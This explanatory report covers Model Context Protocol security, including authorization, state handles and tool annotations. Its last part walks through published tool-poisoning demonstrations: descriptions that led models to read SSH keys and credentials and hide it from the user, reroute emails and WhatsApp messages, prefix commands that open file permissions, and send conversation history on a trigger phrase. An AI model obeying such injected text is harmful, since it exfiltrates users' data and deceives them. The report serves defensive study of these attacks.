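The server labels each tool list "public" or "private". A gateway may store a public list and serve it to anyone, but it may serve a stored private list only to callers with the same authorisation. If a server gives administrators an extra tool for deleting accounts and mistakenly labels their list public, a gateway could show that tool to every employee. Unauthorised calls to the tool should still fail, because Model Context Protocol's *Caching* page forbids servers to rely on the label alone for access control. If a public list contained a poisoned description, the gateway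 could also pass it to many users until the stored copy expired.

McCaffrey's proposal is inconsistent about what a missing label should mean. A comment in its code treats an unlabelled list as public, but the section on compatibility makes the label compulsory on the grounds that there is no safe default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python library for building servers has a cautious default, which marks every result as private with a lifetime of zero.

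### Names that are unique only within one server

Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. Under MCP, the host should distinguish them, for example by prefixing each name with a server identifier. A central register of names would avoid such collisions, but every developer would have to apply to it before publishing a tool.

The identifier needs to come from a reliable source. Servers report their own names, and the protocol neither verifies them nor guarantees that they are unique, so a malicious server could call itself "GitHub". The maintainers therefore advise against using these names to tell tools apart or to make security decisions. A host could instead use the server's web address or a label the user chose when adding the server.

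Tool names should be 1 to 128 characters long and use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. This rules out look-alike letters from other alphabets, although a capital I and a lower-case l still look the same in many fonts. Names should also be case-sensitive, so `getUser` and `getuser` can be two different tools. These rules are recommendations, so a client can't assume that every server follows them.

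Prefixes ensure that the host sends a call to the server whose tool the model selected. They don't control the selection, which the model bases partly on the descriptions. If the user has two search tools, either developer can write a description that presents its own tool as the better choice.

### Optional output schemas

The June 2025 revision introduced structured tool output (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A tool definition can now include an optional output schema, which defines the form of the results. If a server provides a schema, its structured results must conform to it, and the client should check that they do.

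A host can use an output schema to enforce the kind of restricted weather report described earlier, but only if the schema excludes free text. The example on the *Tools* page requires numbers for temperature and humidity but accepts any string for the description of conditions. A client that enforced this schema would block a sentence in the temperature field but allow it in the conditions field.

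Even a strict schema protects the model only if the model receives the part of the result that the client checked. A result can contain both structured data and ordinary text. For compatibility with older clients, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page recommends that servers also include the structured data as text, but one of its own examples does not do this. In that example, a tool for listing users returns a structured list of two people, and the accompanying text is an English sentence about them. If a client validated the list but gave the model the sentence, the validation would not protect the model.

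The maintainers acknowledge the underlying confusion, but describe it as a problem for developers and not specifically as a security flaw. An August 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explained that server developers can't know which form of a result a given client will show the model. The November roadmap includes a redesign of tool results to resolve this. Until then, a careful host should validate the exact content it passes to the model.

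### Error messages that reach the model

MCP reports failures in two ways. A protocol error means that the request itself is wrong, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result marked as a failure, and clients should pass it to the model. Clients may also pass on protocol errors, but the maintainers expect these to be less useful to the model.

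The March 2025 specification listed invalid arguments among the protocol errors, so a model that wrote a date in the wrong format might never receive the reason its call failed. In November 2025, the maintainers clarified that servers should report input validation errors as tool execution errors so that models can correct their calls (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Requests that don't fit the basic structure of a tool call remain protocol errors.

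Because these explanations are free text from the server, they carry the same risk of prompt injection as other results. The *Tools* page's example of an execution error contains only a sentence, with no structured data that a client could check. A malicious server could reject a correct call and use the explanation to ask for information that the task doesn't need. An honest server's message could also carry an injection if it quotes the rejected input, which may include a sentence from a stranger's email. Automatic retries also make rate limits more important, since a model may keep adjusting a call that can never succeed.

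### The debate over annotations

In March 2025, the specification's designers added annotations, which tried to describe a tool's risks in a form that software can read. They consisted of an optional title and four true-or-false hints. The table is based on a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

| Hint | What it describes | Default | Possible response by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
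| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False | If true, skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it | True | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a client can safely repeat the same call | False | If true, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

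The defaults are cautious. If a server supplies no annotations, a client should assume that the tool can make changes, including destructive ones, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that the tool reaches the outside world. Many servers supply no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

In the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title. The maintainers compromised by calling all the annotations hints, requiring clients to treat them as untrusted by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them based on the information it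 has about the server.

The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question more pressing. A client that follows them already assumes that an unknown server's tool is destructive, so a warning from the server adds nothing. A claim that the tool is read-only would be new information, but a malicious server would make that claim falsely, so the client cannot safely relax its precautions in response. The hints are more useful when one company runs both the server and the host, because the host can skip needless confirmations based on hints that the company's own staff wrote.

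To use hints this way, a client must know which servers are trustworthy. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. A false read-only hint could therefore cause a client to skip a confirmation that would have stopped a harmful call.

The post suggests testing each proposed annotation by asking whether it would serve as a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract has to be true for the system to be safe, so something other than the server's own statement must enforce it. A company that needs to be certain a tool can't send data outside should block the tool's network access, because labeling the tool as closed to the outside world would not stop a server from sending the data.

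Annotations also describe one tool at a time, while the risk often comes from combining tools. They don't make a model more resistant to injected instructions either. However, a host could use a more detailed annotation to recognise that a session had read untrusted content, and then ask for approval more often. The host would enforce this rule in ordinary code, so the rule would depend on correct annotations but not on the model's judgement.

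Companies that deploy MCP want more kinds of annotations, while developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as an obstacle and rely on sandboxes. Few products make full use of the existing annotations. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations or displayed the annotations when asking for approval. The nearest equivalent in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

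Five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open in March 2026. Two had reached the draft stage: *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, which staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in production, and *Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX*. The other three, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at an earlier stage. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had questioned an early version of the governance proposal because he couldn't see how its annotations would change what a client does.

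The project then formed an interest group to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, still listed the two drafts but not the three individual hints. It added *Tool Resolution*, a draft for checking a tool before a call. This would help with a tool that can either read or delete files, depending on its arguments, because a fixed annotation has to describe the more dangerous use. The result of the check would still come from the server, so the client would still have to decide whether to trust it. The group can recommend changes but cannot adopt them.

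None of the five proposals had become part of the specification by late November 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed none as accepted or final. An older proposal now needs the support of a working group or the core maintainers before its next formal review. One that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, although its supporters can revive it later.

The November roadmap gives these proposals little priority. Its only item on annotations concerns a different set of labels, which state the intended audience and importance of content. Most developers haven't adopted those labels, and the maintainers may withdraw them. The list of changes for the next revision of the Model Context Protocol contains nothing on tool definitions so far, so the four hints from March 2025 remain the standard vocabulary.

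### Fixed manifests and code as alternatives

An older way to connect programs is a fixed API manifest, a file that lists the operations a service offers. An application's developer can review the file and ship it with the application. Changing it then requires a new release, so the service can't alter the text the model reads without the developer's involvement. If the developer also writes the descriptions, as was usual with OpenAI's function calling in 2023, the service has no direct control over them. But users must wait for the developer to add each new tool, and MCP was meant to remove that work. An MCP host could get some of the same protection by accepting only definitions that match an approved copy.

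Another approach gives the model a programming interface and lets it write a short program that calls the functions it needs. The program can pass a customer's address from a database to a mapping service without placing the address in the model's context. It can also keep untrusted text out of the context if the model doesn't need to read it. A type checker can reject some faulty calls before the program runs. But one program may make dozens of calls, so approving each one becomes impractical, and the host needs a secure sandbox to run the code in. The March post on the Model Context Protocol blog warns that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted access to a command line leak data. The model also has to learn what the functions do, usually from documentation, which can contain instructions just as a tool description can.

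MCP is moving towards loading tool definitions only when a task needs them, because tool lists can be large. According to the August post on the Model Context Protocol blog, a model with a hundred tools has to process every definition before the user has asked anything, and it tends to choose less well as the list grows. The maintainers are working on "progressive discovery", in which a server first offers a small entry point and reveals more tools as the conversation narrows. This would keep irrelevant descriptions out of the context, but it would also add new definitions in the middle of a task, possibly after the model had read a stranger's email. A host that wants a person to review each definition would then have to interrupt the work.

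## How the specification treats identity, permission and state

The last of the five checks on a file request is whether Ana may read the payroll report. The server can check this only if it can identify the request as hers. A remote server receives requests over the internet from an AI application, so it needs proof that the application is acting for Ana with her consent.

MCP relies on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without giving it their password. A separate service, the authorization server, checks who the person is and asks what the application may do. It then issues an access token, a string that the application presents with its requests. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the exchange. If Ana connected her assistant to her company's reports server, it would go as follows:

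1. The client sends a request without a token. The reports server refuses it and points the client to a document that names the authorization server.
2. The client opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. It states its own identity, the address of the reports server and the permissions it wants.
3. Ana signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a code.
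4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also reveals a secret value that it generated earlier, so someone who had intercepted only the code couldn't redeem it.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the reports server checks it every time.

Ana proves her identity only to the authorization server, so the assistant and the reports server never receive her password. The secret value proves that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the exchange. The token shows the reports server that the authorization server approved this access on Ana's behalf. Since the client sends the token in an HTTP header, the token doesn't need to appear in the model's context.

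### Five versions of the rules

MCP had none of this at launch. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) traced the changes through the official changelogs.

| Revision | Main change | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework | None, since developers had to devise their own access control |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Clients had no common way to obtain permission |
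| June 2025 | Servers check tokens but no longer issue them, and clients must name the server a token is for (RFC 8707) | A malicious server could obtain tokens that worked elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a published metadata document, and servers can request permissions in stages | Clients and servers often have no earlier relationship, and first requests were too broad |
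| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names one (RFC 9207) | A client could send one authorization server's code to another |

In the March 2025 specification's worked example, the MCP server also acted as the authorization server. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, explained that from June a dedicated authorization server would handle logins and issue tokens. The contributors wanted MCP to fit the OAuth systems that organisations already had.

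The June revision also introduced audience-bound tokens. Suppose Ana's company has a calendar server and a reports server that trust the same authorization server. If Ana's calendar token works on both, whoever controls the calendar server can use it to read her reports. An audience-bound token lists the calendar server as its audience, so the reports server must reject it. The client must specify the intended server in every token request, but the authorization server may not support the feature. Regardless, the Model Context Protocol security rules require each server to verify that a token was meant for it.

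The November change concerns how clients identify themselves to authorization servers. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, a client registers automatically with each authorization server it uses. Under the new method, the client's identifier is the web address of a Client ID Metadata Document, in which the developer publishes the client's name and the addresses that may receive authorization codes. The authorization server fetches the document and can decide which domains to trust. In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in favour of these documents.

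A metadata document shows who controls a domain, but not which program on Ana's laptop is listening for the code. Malicious software there could present a well-known client's document, and Ana would see that client's name on the approval page. Authorization servers must therefore display the name of the host that will receive the code, and should add a warning when that host is the user's own machine.

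The July revision addresses the mix-up attack. An MCP client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one can try to make the client send that server a code issued by a legitimate one. The secret value from step 4 doesn't help, because the client would send that to the attacker too. The client now records which authorization server it is using before it opens the browser, then compares that record with the issuer named in the response. It must compare the two strings exactly, without adjusting capital letters or trailing slashes, which leaves less room for two programs to interpret an address differently.

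In their announcement of the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol maintainers called the check a defence that takes little effort against an attack that is more common when one client uses many servers. But the specification only encourages authorization servers to name themselves, and the client skips the check if a server has not advertised that it does so. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* advises developers to treat the issuer's name as mandatory already, since the maintainers plan to require it. The fix also requires clients to keep separate credentials for each authorization server.

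Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the July refinements is new to OAuth. They adapt established practice to a setting where one client deals with many organisations. Older servers may not follow them, and Dhamsania expects any server built in MCP's first year to rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped.

OAuth also adds to the input that a client must validate. During the exchange, the client fetches several addresses that the MCP server supplied, directly or indirectly. A malicious server could supply the address of a machine inside the company's network, as it could through an outside reference in a schema. Under MCP's security guidance, clients should require encrypted connections and block private addresses, including after a redirect. The guidance advises against writing the address filter by hand, because attackers can encode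 an address in ways that a hand-written filter misses. Clients must also never use a command shell to open a login page, since the shell could run part of the address as a command.

### How a proxy becomes a confused deputy

Many MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. Suppose Ana's company runs one for an outside file-storage service. The proxy registered with the storage service once, so it uses the same identifier there for every client. When Ana first approves the connection, the storage service sets a cookie in her browser that records her approval of the proxy.

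An attacker registers a client with the proxy and persuades Ana to open a link that starts a new login. The storage service recognises the proxy's identifier and the cookie, so it skips its approval page. The proxy then sends its own code to the attacker's client, which can exchange it for access to Ana's files. The storage service checked whether Ana trusts the proxy, but neither it nor the proxy checked whether she trusts the attacker's client. Similarly, the operating system at Tymshare checked the compiler's permission but not the customer's.

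The attack needs four conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed identifier with the outside service.
- Clients can register with the proxy automatically.
- The outside service remembers earlier consent.
- The proxy doesn't ask for consent to each client.

The proxy's developer can always remove the last condition, and the Model Context Protocol guidance requires this. The proxy must keep a record of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending a user to the outside service. Its own approval page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the result. That address must exactly match the registered one.

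The proxy uses a random, single-use value to link Ana's approval to the response that comes back. It should store that value in her browser only after she approves, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the approval page. The March 2025 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification had described servers that, like this proxy, act as both a client of the outside service and an authorization server for MCP clients. It told them to consider the security implications of chaining tokens, but it did not require consent for each client.

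### Why servers can't pass tokens on

In a simpler design, the client would obtain a token for the storage service and the proxy would forward it unchanged, so the developer would have no outside tokens to manage. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it.

First, if the proxy doesn't check a token's audience, it can't distinguish a token issued for it from one that an attacker stole from another service. The attacker could then use the proxy to extract data. Second, the storage service may accept a request because it came through the proxy, even if the proxy never checked the token. Its logs may also attribute the request to the wrong program, which makes a break-in harder to investigate. Rate limits that depend on the caller's identity can fail for the same reason.

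To prevent this, a server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it and must use a separate token for the outside service. The proxy gets that second token from the storage service's own authorization server, as an ordinary client. Neither rule replaces consent for each client. In the attack on Ana's storage account, every token could have the correct audience, because the attacker obtained the code through the proxy's normal login process.

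The drawback of separate tokens is that the proxy may have to store one for each user, and an intruder would find them all in one place. But the maintainers argue that a proxy may need security controls later even if it only forwards requests today, and that these controls are easier to add if the tokens have been separate from the start.

### Optional authorization and local servers

Authorization is still optional in MCP. Remote servers that support it should follow the OAuth rules, but a server that lets anyone call its tools also conforms to the specification. Open access makes sense for a public weather service. The general requirement to control access still applies to a server that holds private data, but the protocol doesn't prescribe how to meet it.

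Local servers that communicate over standard input and output shouldn't use the OAuth exchange. They take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. A host that starts such a server already controls the connection to it, so a browser login between them would prove little. But the user loses the protections OAuth provides. A key in the environment has no approval page and may have no expiry date or named audience. The Model Context Protocol's November roadmap acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens.

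Without a sandbox, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client, so a server that needs only a key for a weather service could also read the user's documents. The specification only recommends sandboxing, but it requires a host that offers one-click installation to show the complete start-up command and get the user's approval. A local server that uses HTTP needs more care, because other programs on the machine, and sometimes a malicious web page, may be able to connect to it.

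### Broad and narrow permissions

OAuth divides permission into scopes, which are labels such as `files:read` and `files:write`. A client with a broad set of scopes rarely has to interrupt the user, but a thief who steals its token gets everything the token covers, and revoking the token stops all the user's work with the server. Narrow scopes limit the damage but require more approval pages, which people may stop reading if they see many.

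The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and adding others when needed. If Ana's assistant has permission only to read reports and tries to change one, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client sends Ana back to the authorization server to approve that scope, then retries the call. The maintainers suggest that a server ask for closely related scopes together so that users are interrupted less often.

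The rules work against narrow permissions when a server doesn't say which scopes a first request needs, because the client then asks for every scope the server has published. The maintainers chose this default because a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes matter for an unfamiliar service. The default is reasonable only if the server's developer publishes a short list, and the guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

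Scopes also accumulate. When a client requests a new scope, it should also request all the scopes it asked for before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. Over months, a client that started with read access could build up nearly every permission the server offers. The guidance, however, allows authorization servers to grant fewer scopes than a client requests.

A scope also doesn't determine what a person may do with a particular record. Ana's `files:read` scope lets her assistant use the reading tool, but the server still has to check whether she may read the payroll report. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from the authorization vendor Permit.io, makes the same distinction with a tool that deletes customers. A valid token may allow the client to call tools in general, but whether it may delete a particular customer depends on the caller, the data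 and the circumstances.

### Letting the company decide

The Model Context Protocol documentation describes approval by each user as ideal for consumers, because it gives people control over what can access their data. In a company, every employee has to approve every server, and the security team has no central record of these approvals. An employee might also connect a personal account to a work tool.

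The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension moves the decision to grant access to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in. An administrator enables a server for certain groups or roles. When an employee signs in to the host, the client obtains a signed statement of her identity and exchanges it for a token from the server's authorization server. She sees no approval page for individual servers.

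The extension became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic added it to Claude, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. Visual Studio Code also supports it, as do servers from Asana, Figma, Linear and others.

Central control makes it easier to apply one policy and to remove access when someone leaves. But an administrator's mistake can connect a whole department to an unsuitable server, and employees see no approval page where they might notice the error.

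### From sessions to state handles

Until July 2026, a client and a remote server could begin with a handshake, and the server then gave the client a session identifier to send with later requests. A shopping server could keep one basket for each session, so tool calls didn't have to mention the basket.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from MCP, argued that developers couldn't rely on them because nobody had defined when a session began or ended. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. A shopping basket stored in a session could therefore vanish before the next call, or unrelated conversations could end up sharing it. Alexander, one of MCP's core maintainers, surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers and reported that 90% had no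 application code that referred to the session identifier. Only 2.5% used it to store application data. A language model classified the code, so the figures are approximate, and companies' private servers may differ.

A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a state handle. For example, the tool `create_basket` returns a `basket_id`, and the model includes that ID in later calls to `add_item`. The model can create two baskets, or share one with another agent. When a user reopens a saved conversation, the handle is still in the text.

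That visibility also creates the main security concern. A session identifier travelled in an HTTP header and didn't need to enter the model's context, but a handle is part of that context. The handle can end up in chat logs and other agents' prompts, and a user may copy it into a message without realising what it is.

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri say the redesign ends the theft of protocol sessions. They work for Akamai, which sells web security, and wrote before the final release. They warn that developers of MCP servers are increasingly responsible for security decisions the protocol used to enforce. If a server issues predictable handles or accepts any handle it receives, an attacker could take over another user's work. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, goes further and argues that enforcement has moved from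 the protocol to the endpoints. He says a handle works as a valid credential for an attacker who reads or plants it through prompt injection.

Alexander had anticipated this objection. He compares a handle to the identifier in a Google document's address, which appears in browser histories without giving anyone access. A handle only names something, so the server should check on every call whether the caller has a right to it. The official guidance likewise forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Hardy's preferred solution, the capability, differs in that the token itself grants the right.

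Kale's description therefore fits servers that skip the check or have no authentication. If a server does check, an attacker who learns Ana's `basket_id` can't use it from another account. But the critics are right that the protection depends on each developer. MCP treats a handle as an ordinary string, so it can't distinguish handles from other strings or enforce rules about them. The same was partly true of sessions. Alexander notes that MCP's Python library looked up a session by its identifier without checking that the caller had started it. Any other authenticated user who obtained the identifier could take over the session.

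The official guidance suggests that servers store each handle with the user identity from the verified token and reject the handle if anyone else presents it. This is safe for a private basket, but it prevents users from sharing state with a colleague, which Alexander claims is one of the benefits of handles. A server that allows sharing needs a list of who may use each item, as Google Docs has. The Agentic AI Foundation has published a worked example that gives each handle 128 random bits and an expiry time, and ties it to the client's verified identity. That identity shows which application is connecting, but may not distinguish between two people who use it.

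### State that the client returns

A similar problem arises when a server needs an answer during a call. The server used to send the client a question over an open connection. Now it returns the question with a block of state, and the client repeats the original call with the answer and the same block. Servers may ask questions only while handling a client's request, so a malicious server can no longer prompt a user at an arbitrary moment.

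The client could alter the block before returning it. In an example from the release candidate, a server asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files, and the block is an unsigned, encoded list of those files. If a real server trusted such a list, a client could get approval to delete three files and then substitute others. The server should sign the block or keep the list on its own side, and it should still check that the caller is allowed to delete each file. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification warns developers to verify this state but doesn't prescribe a method.

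The July revision also deprecated sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. Eight months earlier, the Model Context Protocol had extended sampling so that these requests could include tools. The recommended replacement is to connect servers directly to a model provider. Sampling will keep working for at least a year, and removing it will require a separate proposal. Once hosts drop it, servers won't be able to use it to prompt the user's model, but their tool descriptions and results will still reach the model.

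Roots, another deprecated feature, let a client tell a server which folders to work in. One suggested replacement is to pass the folder as a tool argument. The model writes that argument, so a server can't treat it as a limit on what the model may access. The limit has to come from the server's configuration or the user's access rights.

### Handles on servers without authentication

A server that doesn't know who is calling can't check whether a handle belongs to the caller, so the handle works like a password, giving anyone who has it access to whatever it refers to. Alexander recommends generating such handles from at least 128 bits of secure randomness and giving them a limited lifetime. 128 bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which makes guessing one infeasible.

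Randomness doesn't protect a handle that leaks, and a handle in the model's context can leak in many ways. A planted instruction could cause the model to include the handle in an email. It could also cause the model to use a handle that the attacker created, which would put the user's data in a basket the attacker can open. Kale's warning about stolen credentials applies here. Alexander compares the arrangement to a sharing link that works for anyone who has it, which may be acceptable for a shopping basket but not for medical records. His advice on such handles is not a requirement.

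Sessions are also still in use. Servers that depend on them can stay on an older version of the protocol until they migrate, and a client that supports both the older and newer versions will keep using sessions with those servers.

### What a valid token can't show

OAuth doesn't prevent the earlier attack, in which a planted email leads Ana's assistant to fetch the payroll file. The server accepts the request because it carries Ana's own token, issued for the right server with the right scope, and any handle in the call is also hers.

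Audience-bound tokens stop a malicious server from using Ana's payroll token itself, but the server doesn't need the token if its text can get the model to make the call. Dhamsania describes how instructions from one compromised server can influence calls to uncompromised servers. The host is then the confused deputy, since it holds valid tokens for every server Ana has connected.

Narrow permissions can still limit the harm. If the assistant lacks the scope to change a file, a planted instruction to do so will bring up an approval page, and Ana may wonder why. The page will show the permission but not the sentence in the email that led to the request. With enterprise-managed authorization, she may not see a page at all.

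In their August post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged that authorization assumes a person is approving access in a browser, although many callers are now agents acting for someone who isn't present. The maintainers want agents to have their own identities and to be able to give their sub-agents narrower authority. An agent that only summarises email could then work without access to payroll, so an attacker who planted an instruction in an email would have less to exploit.

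They also plan to finalise Demonstrating Proof of Possession, a standard under which a client proves with each request that it holds a secret key. A stolen token would be useless without the key, but an assistant acting on injected text would still pass the check because it is the genuine client and has the key.

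## Demonstrations of attacks through tool descriptions

In April 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious tool description could make widely used AI applications leak data and misuse other tools. Invariant Labs, which developed security tools for AI agents, published the first report, *MCP Security Notification* (2025), on 1 April. The report introduced the term "tool poisoning".

### Two experiments in Cursor

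Invariant's researchers tested Cursor, an AI code editor that can read the user's files. In the first experiment, they connected it to a server with a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a free-text argument. The tool's description contained instructions to read two private files, copy their contents into that argument and not mention this to the user. When the user asked for a sum, the model did all of this. One file typically holds credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other was an SSH key, which can be used to log in to remote computers.

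The call satisfied the tool's input schema because the contents of a file are a string. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the notice, points out in his own account that the attack injected no code. The model followed the text it received, and Cursor passed on the model's output without checking it.

In the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with another addition tool. The addition tool's description falsely claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent every email to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The only trace in the log was the address in the call's arguments. Invariant calls this kind of influence across servers "shadowing", and it doesn't require the model to call the malicious tool.

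The second result was possible because descriptions from all connected servers enter the same model context, and no rule there limits a description to its own tool. A description that mentions another server's tool isn't necessarily an attack. For example, a travel company might reasonably advise the model to check another server's calendar before booking a flight. Cursor's users couldn't judge the descriptions for themselves because the editor showed them which tools existed but not how they were described.

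### Influence before any call

*Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, focuses on when the attack can begin. A tool description can affect the model as soon as the client connects, before anyone has used the server's tools. The company calls this "line jumping".

Trail of Bits tested a tool description that falsely claimed the user's operating system required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix was itself a command that gave every account on the computer permission to read and change files in the user's home folder. The clients and models tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools. The claim resembled the technical documentation that tool descriptions normally contain.

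This attack can succeed even when two of MCP's protections work as designed. Hosts should get the user's consent before they call a tool, but the attack never requires the user to approve a call to the attacker's tool. Hosts also keep each server's connection separate, but the attack requires no messages between the two servers, because the attacker's tool description influences how the model uses the other server's tools.

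A description can also have no visible effect until a chosen condition is met. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the model sent the whole conversation to the malicious server once the user typed a common polite phrase. Trail of Bits suggests that an attacker could instead wait for something that looks like a bank account number or a password. Someone who tried the tool a few times before approving it might see only normal behaviour, although the full description would reveal the condition.

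The security blog Embrace The Red, in *MCP*, reported similar results from harmless tests. In one test, a tool description changed the answer to a simple sum in Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. In another, Claude followed a description's instructions to tell a joke and not call the tool. The blog also demonstrated the problem with ChatGPT's custom actions, which use an older format called OpenAPI. Any system that puts an outside developer's descriptions in the model's context has the same weakness, so replacing MCP with another such protocol wouldn't remove it.

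These experiments prove that the attack is possible, and other people can check it using the published examples. They don't show how often anyone attempts the attack or how often it would succeed, since Invariant and Trail of Bits reported no success rates. Li and Gao (2025) tested the attack more systematically in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. They ran each experiment five times on ten combinations of host and model, and confirmed that a malicious description could steer the model's choice of tool and arguments. They too present their trials as evidence of feasibility, not as an estimate of success rates. Estimating those rates requires larger controlled tests, which other researchers have since run.

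### What the user sees when approving a call

Hosts commonly ask the user to approve each tool call. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) tested this protection. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a malicious one that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server's tool description changed how the model used WhatsApp. When the user asked to send a message, the model sent it to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history.

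The model never called the fact-of-the-day tool. The stolen data travelled through WhatsApp, whose encryption didn't protect it because the user's own assistant was the sender. Putting the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the server's code did nothing harmful. The attack worked only if the assistant had already loaded the chat history into its context and the user approved the message.

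The table shows what a host would ask the user to approve in each demonstration, and what the user would have to notice to stop the attack.

| Demonstration | Request to the user | Sign of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Addition tool (Invariant Labs) | Add two numbers | Private files in an extra argument, which Cursor's dialog didn't show in full |
| Email (Invariant Labs) | Send an email through the trusted server | The wrong recipient |
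| False system information (Trail of Bits) | Run a command | An unfamiliar prefix |
| Conversation history (Trail of Bits) | Run the attacker's spelling checker | The whole conversation in the arguments |
| WhatsApp (Invariant Labs) | Send a message through the trusted server | An unfamiliar phone number, and extra text out of view to the right |

A careful user could have caught some of these attacks. The WhatsApp dialog seemed to contain only a short greeting because Cursor hid the scroll bar that would have shown there was more text. Developers can fix this interface flaw. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) urged developers to show such details and to treat the specification's recommendation of human approval as a requirement.

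Better dialogs would not solve every problem. Trail of Bits notes that people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well, so they may not recognise a harmful addition to an unfamiliar command. All four hosts that Li and Gao examined (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) also let users turn on some form of automatic approval, though they ask for confirmation by default.

The most serious limitation of user approval is that it covers the tool call but not the text that led to it. The request to send a WhatsApp message names the WhatsApp server, which the user trusts, but does not show that another server's description affected the message. Some harms may not involve a tool call, so a host that asks for approval only of tool calls would not prompt the user. Trail of Bits suggests, without demonstrating it, that a description could lead a model to write subtly insecure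 code or leave out security warnings.

### Change after approval

In the WhatsApp demonstration, a user who read the tool descriptions before connecting the malicious server would have found nothing wrong. The server first published an accurate description of its fact-of-the-day tool. It switched to a harmful one the second time it started, and the host didn't request approval again.

Invariant had described this possibility, the "rug pull", in its first notice. It compared the problem to one in software package indexes, where an attacker can publish a harmless package and add malicious code later. An attacker can also limit the harmful description to a short period or to certain users, so an investigator who connects later sees only the harmless one.

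A host can pick up a changed tool description during ordinary use. According to Li and Gao, hosts fetch the latest definitions when they restart, when the user turns a server off and on again, or when they detect a change in the configuration file. In *Why MCP security is different*, Schneider cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients don't ask for approval again after a description changes.

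Schneider also distinguishes between remote and local servers. The operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any moment, but a local server comes as a package, so changing its descriptions normally requires a new version to reach the user's machine. That gives the user a chance to inspect the update, although Schneider thinks few people do. The user may not get this chance, however, because two common start-up commands, `npx` and `uvx`, fetch the package afresh each time they run it, as Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the Protocol*. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the switch was part of the server's program from the start, so keeping the same version of the package wouldn't have prevented it. A user could have found the switch by reading the code, but not by reading the description alone.

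Willison considered this part of the problem preventable, because a client can show users the original descriptions and alert them to any change. Users who compare the descriptions themselves could miss a change, because a description can contain characters that the model reads but the interface doesn't display. Embrace The Red demonstrated this with Claude, using invisible text in an innocent-looking description to make it call a different tool first.

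The protocol's maintainers haven't settled how hosts should treat such changes. The Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group, which reviews threats and proposals, has the question on its agenda and lists three options: treating a change as a new version, as a reason to ask for approval again, or as a security event. The choice matters because honest developers also edit their descriptions, and users might ignore a warning that appeared after every small correction.

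### Hostile text in an honest tool's results

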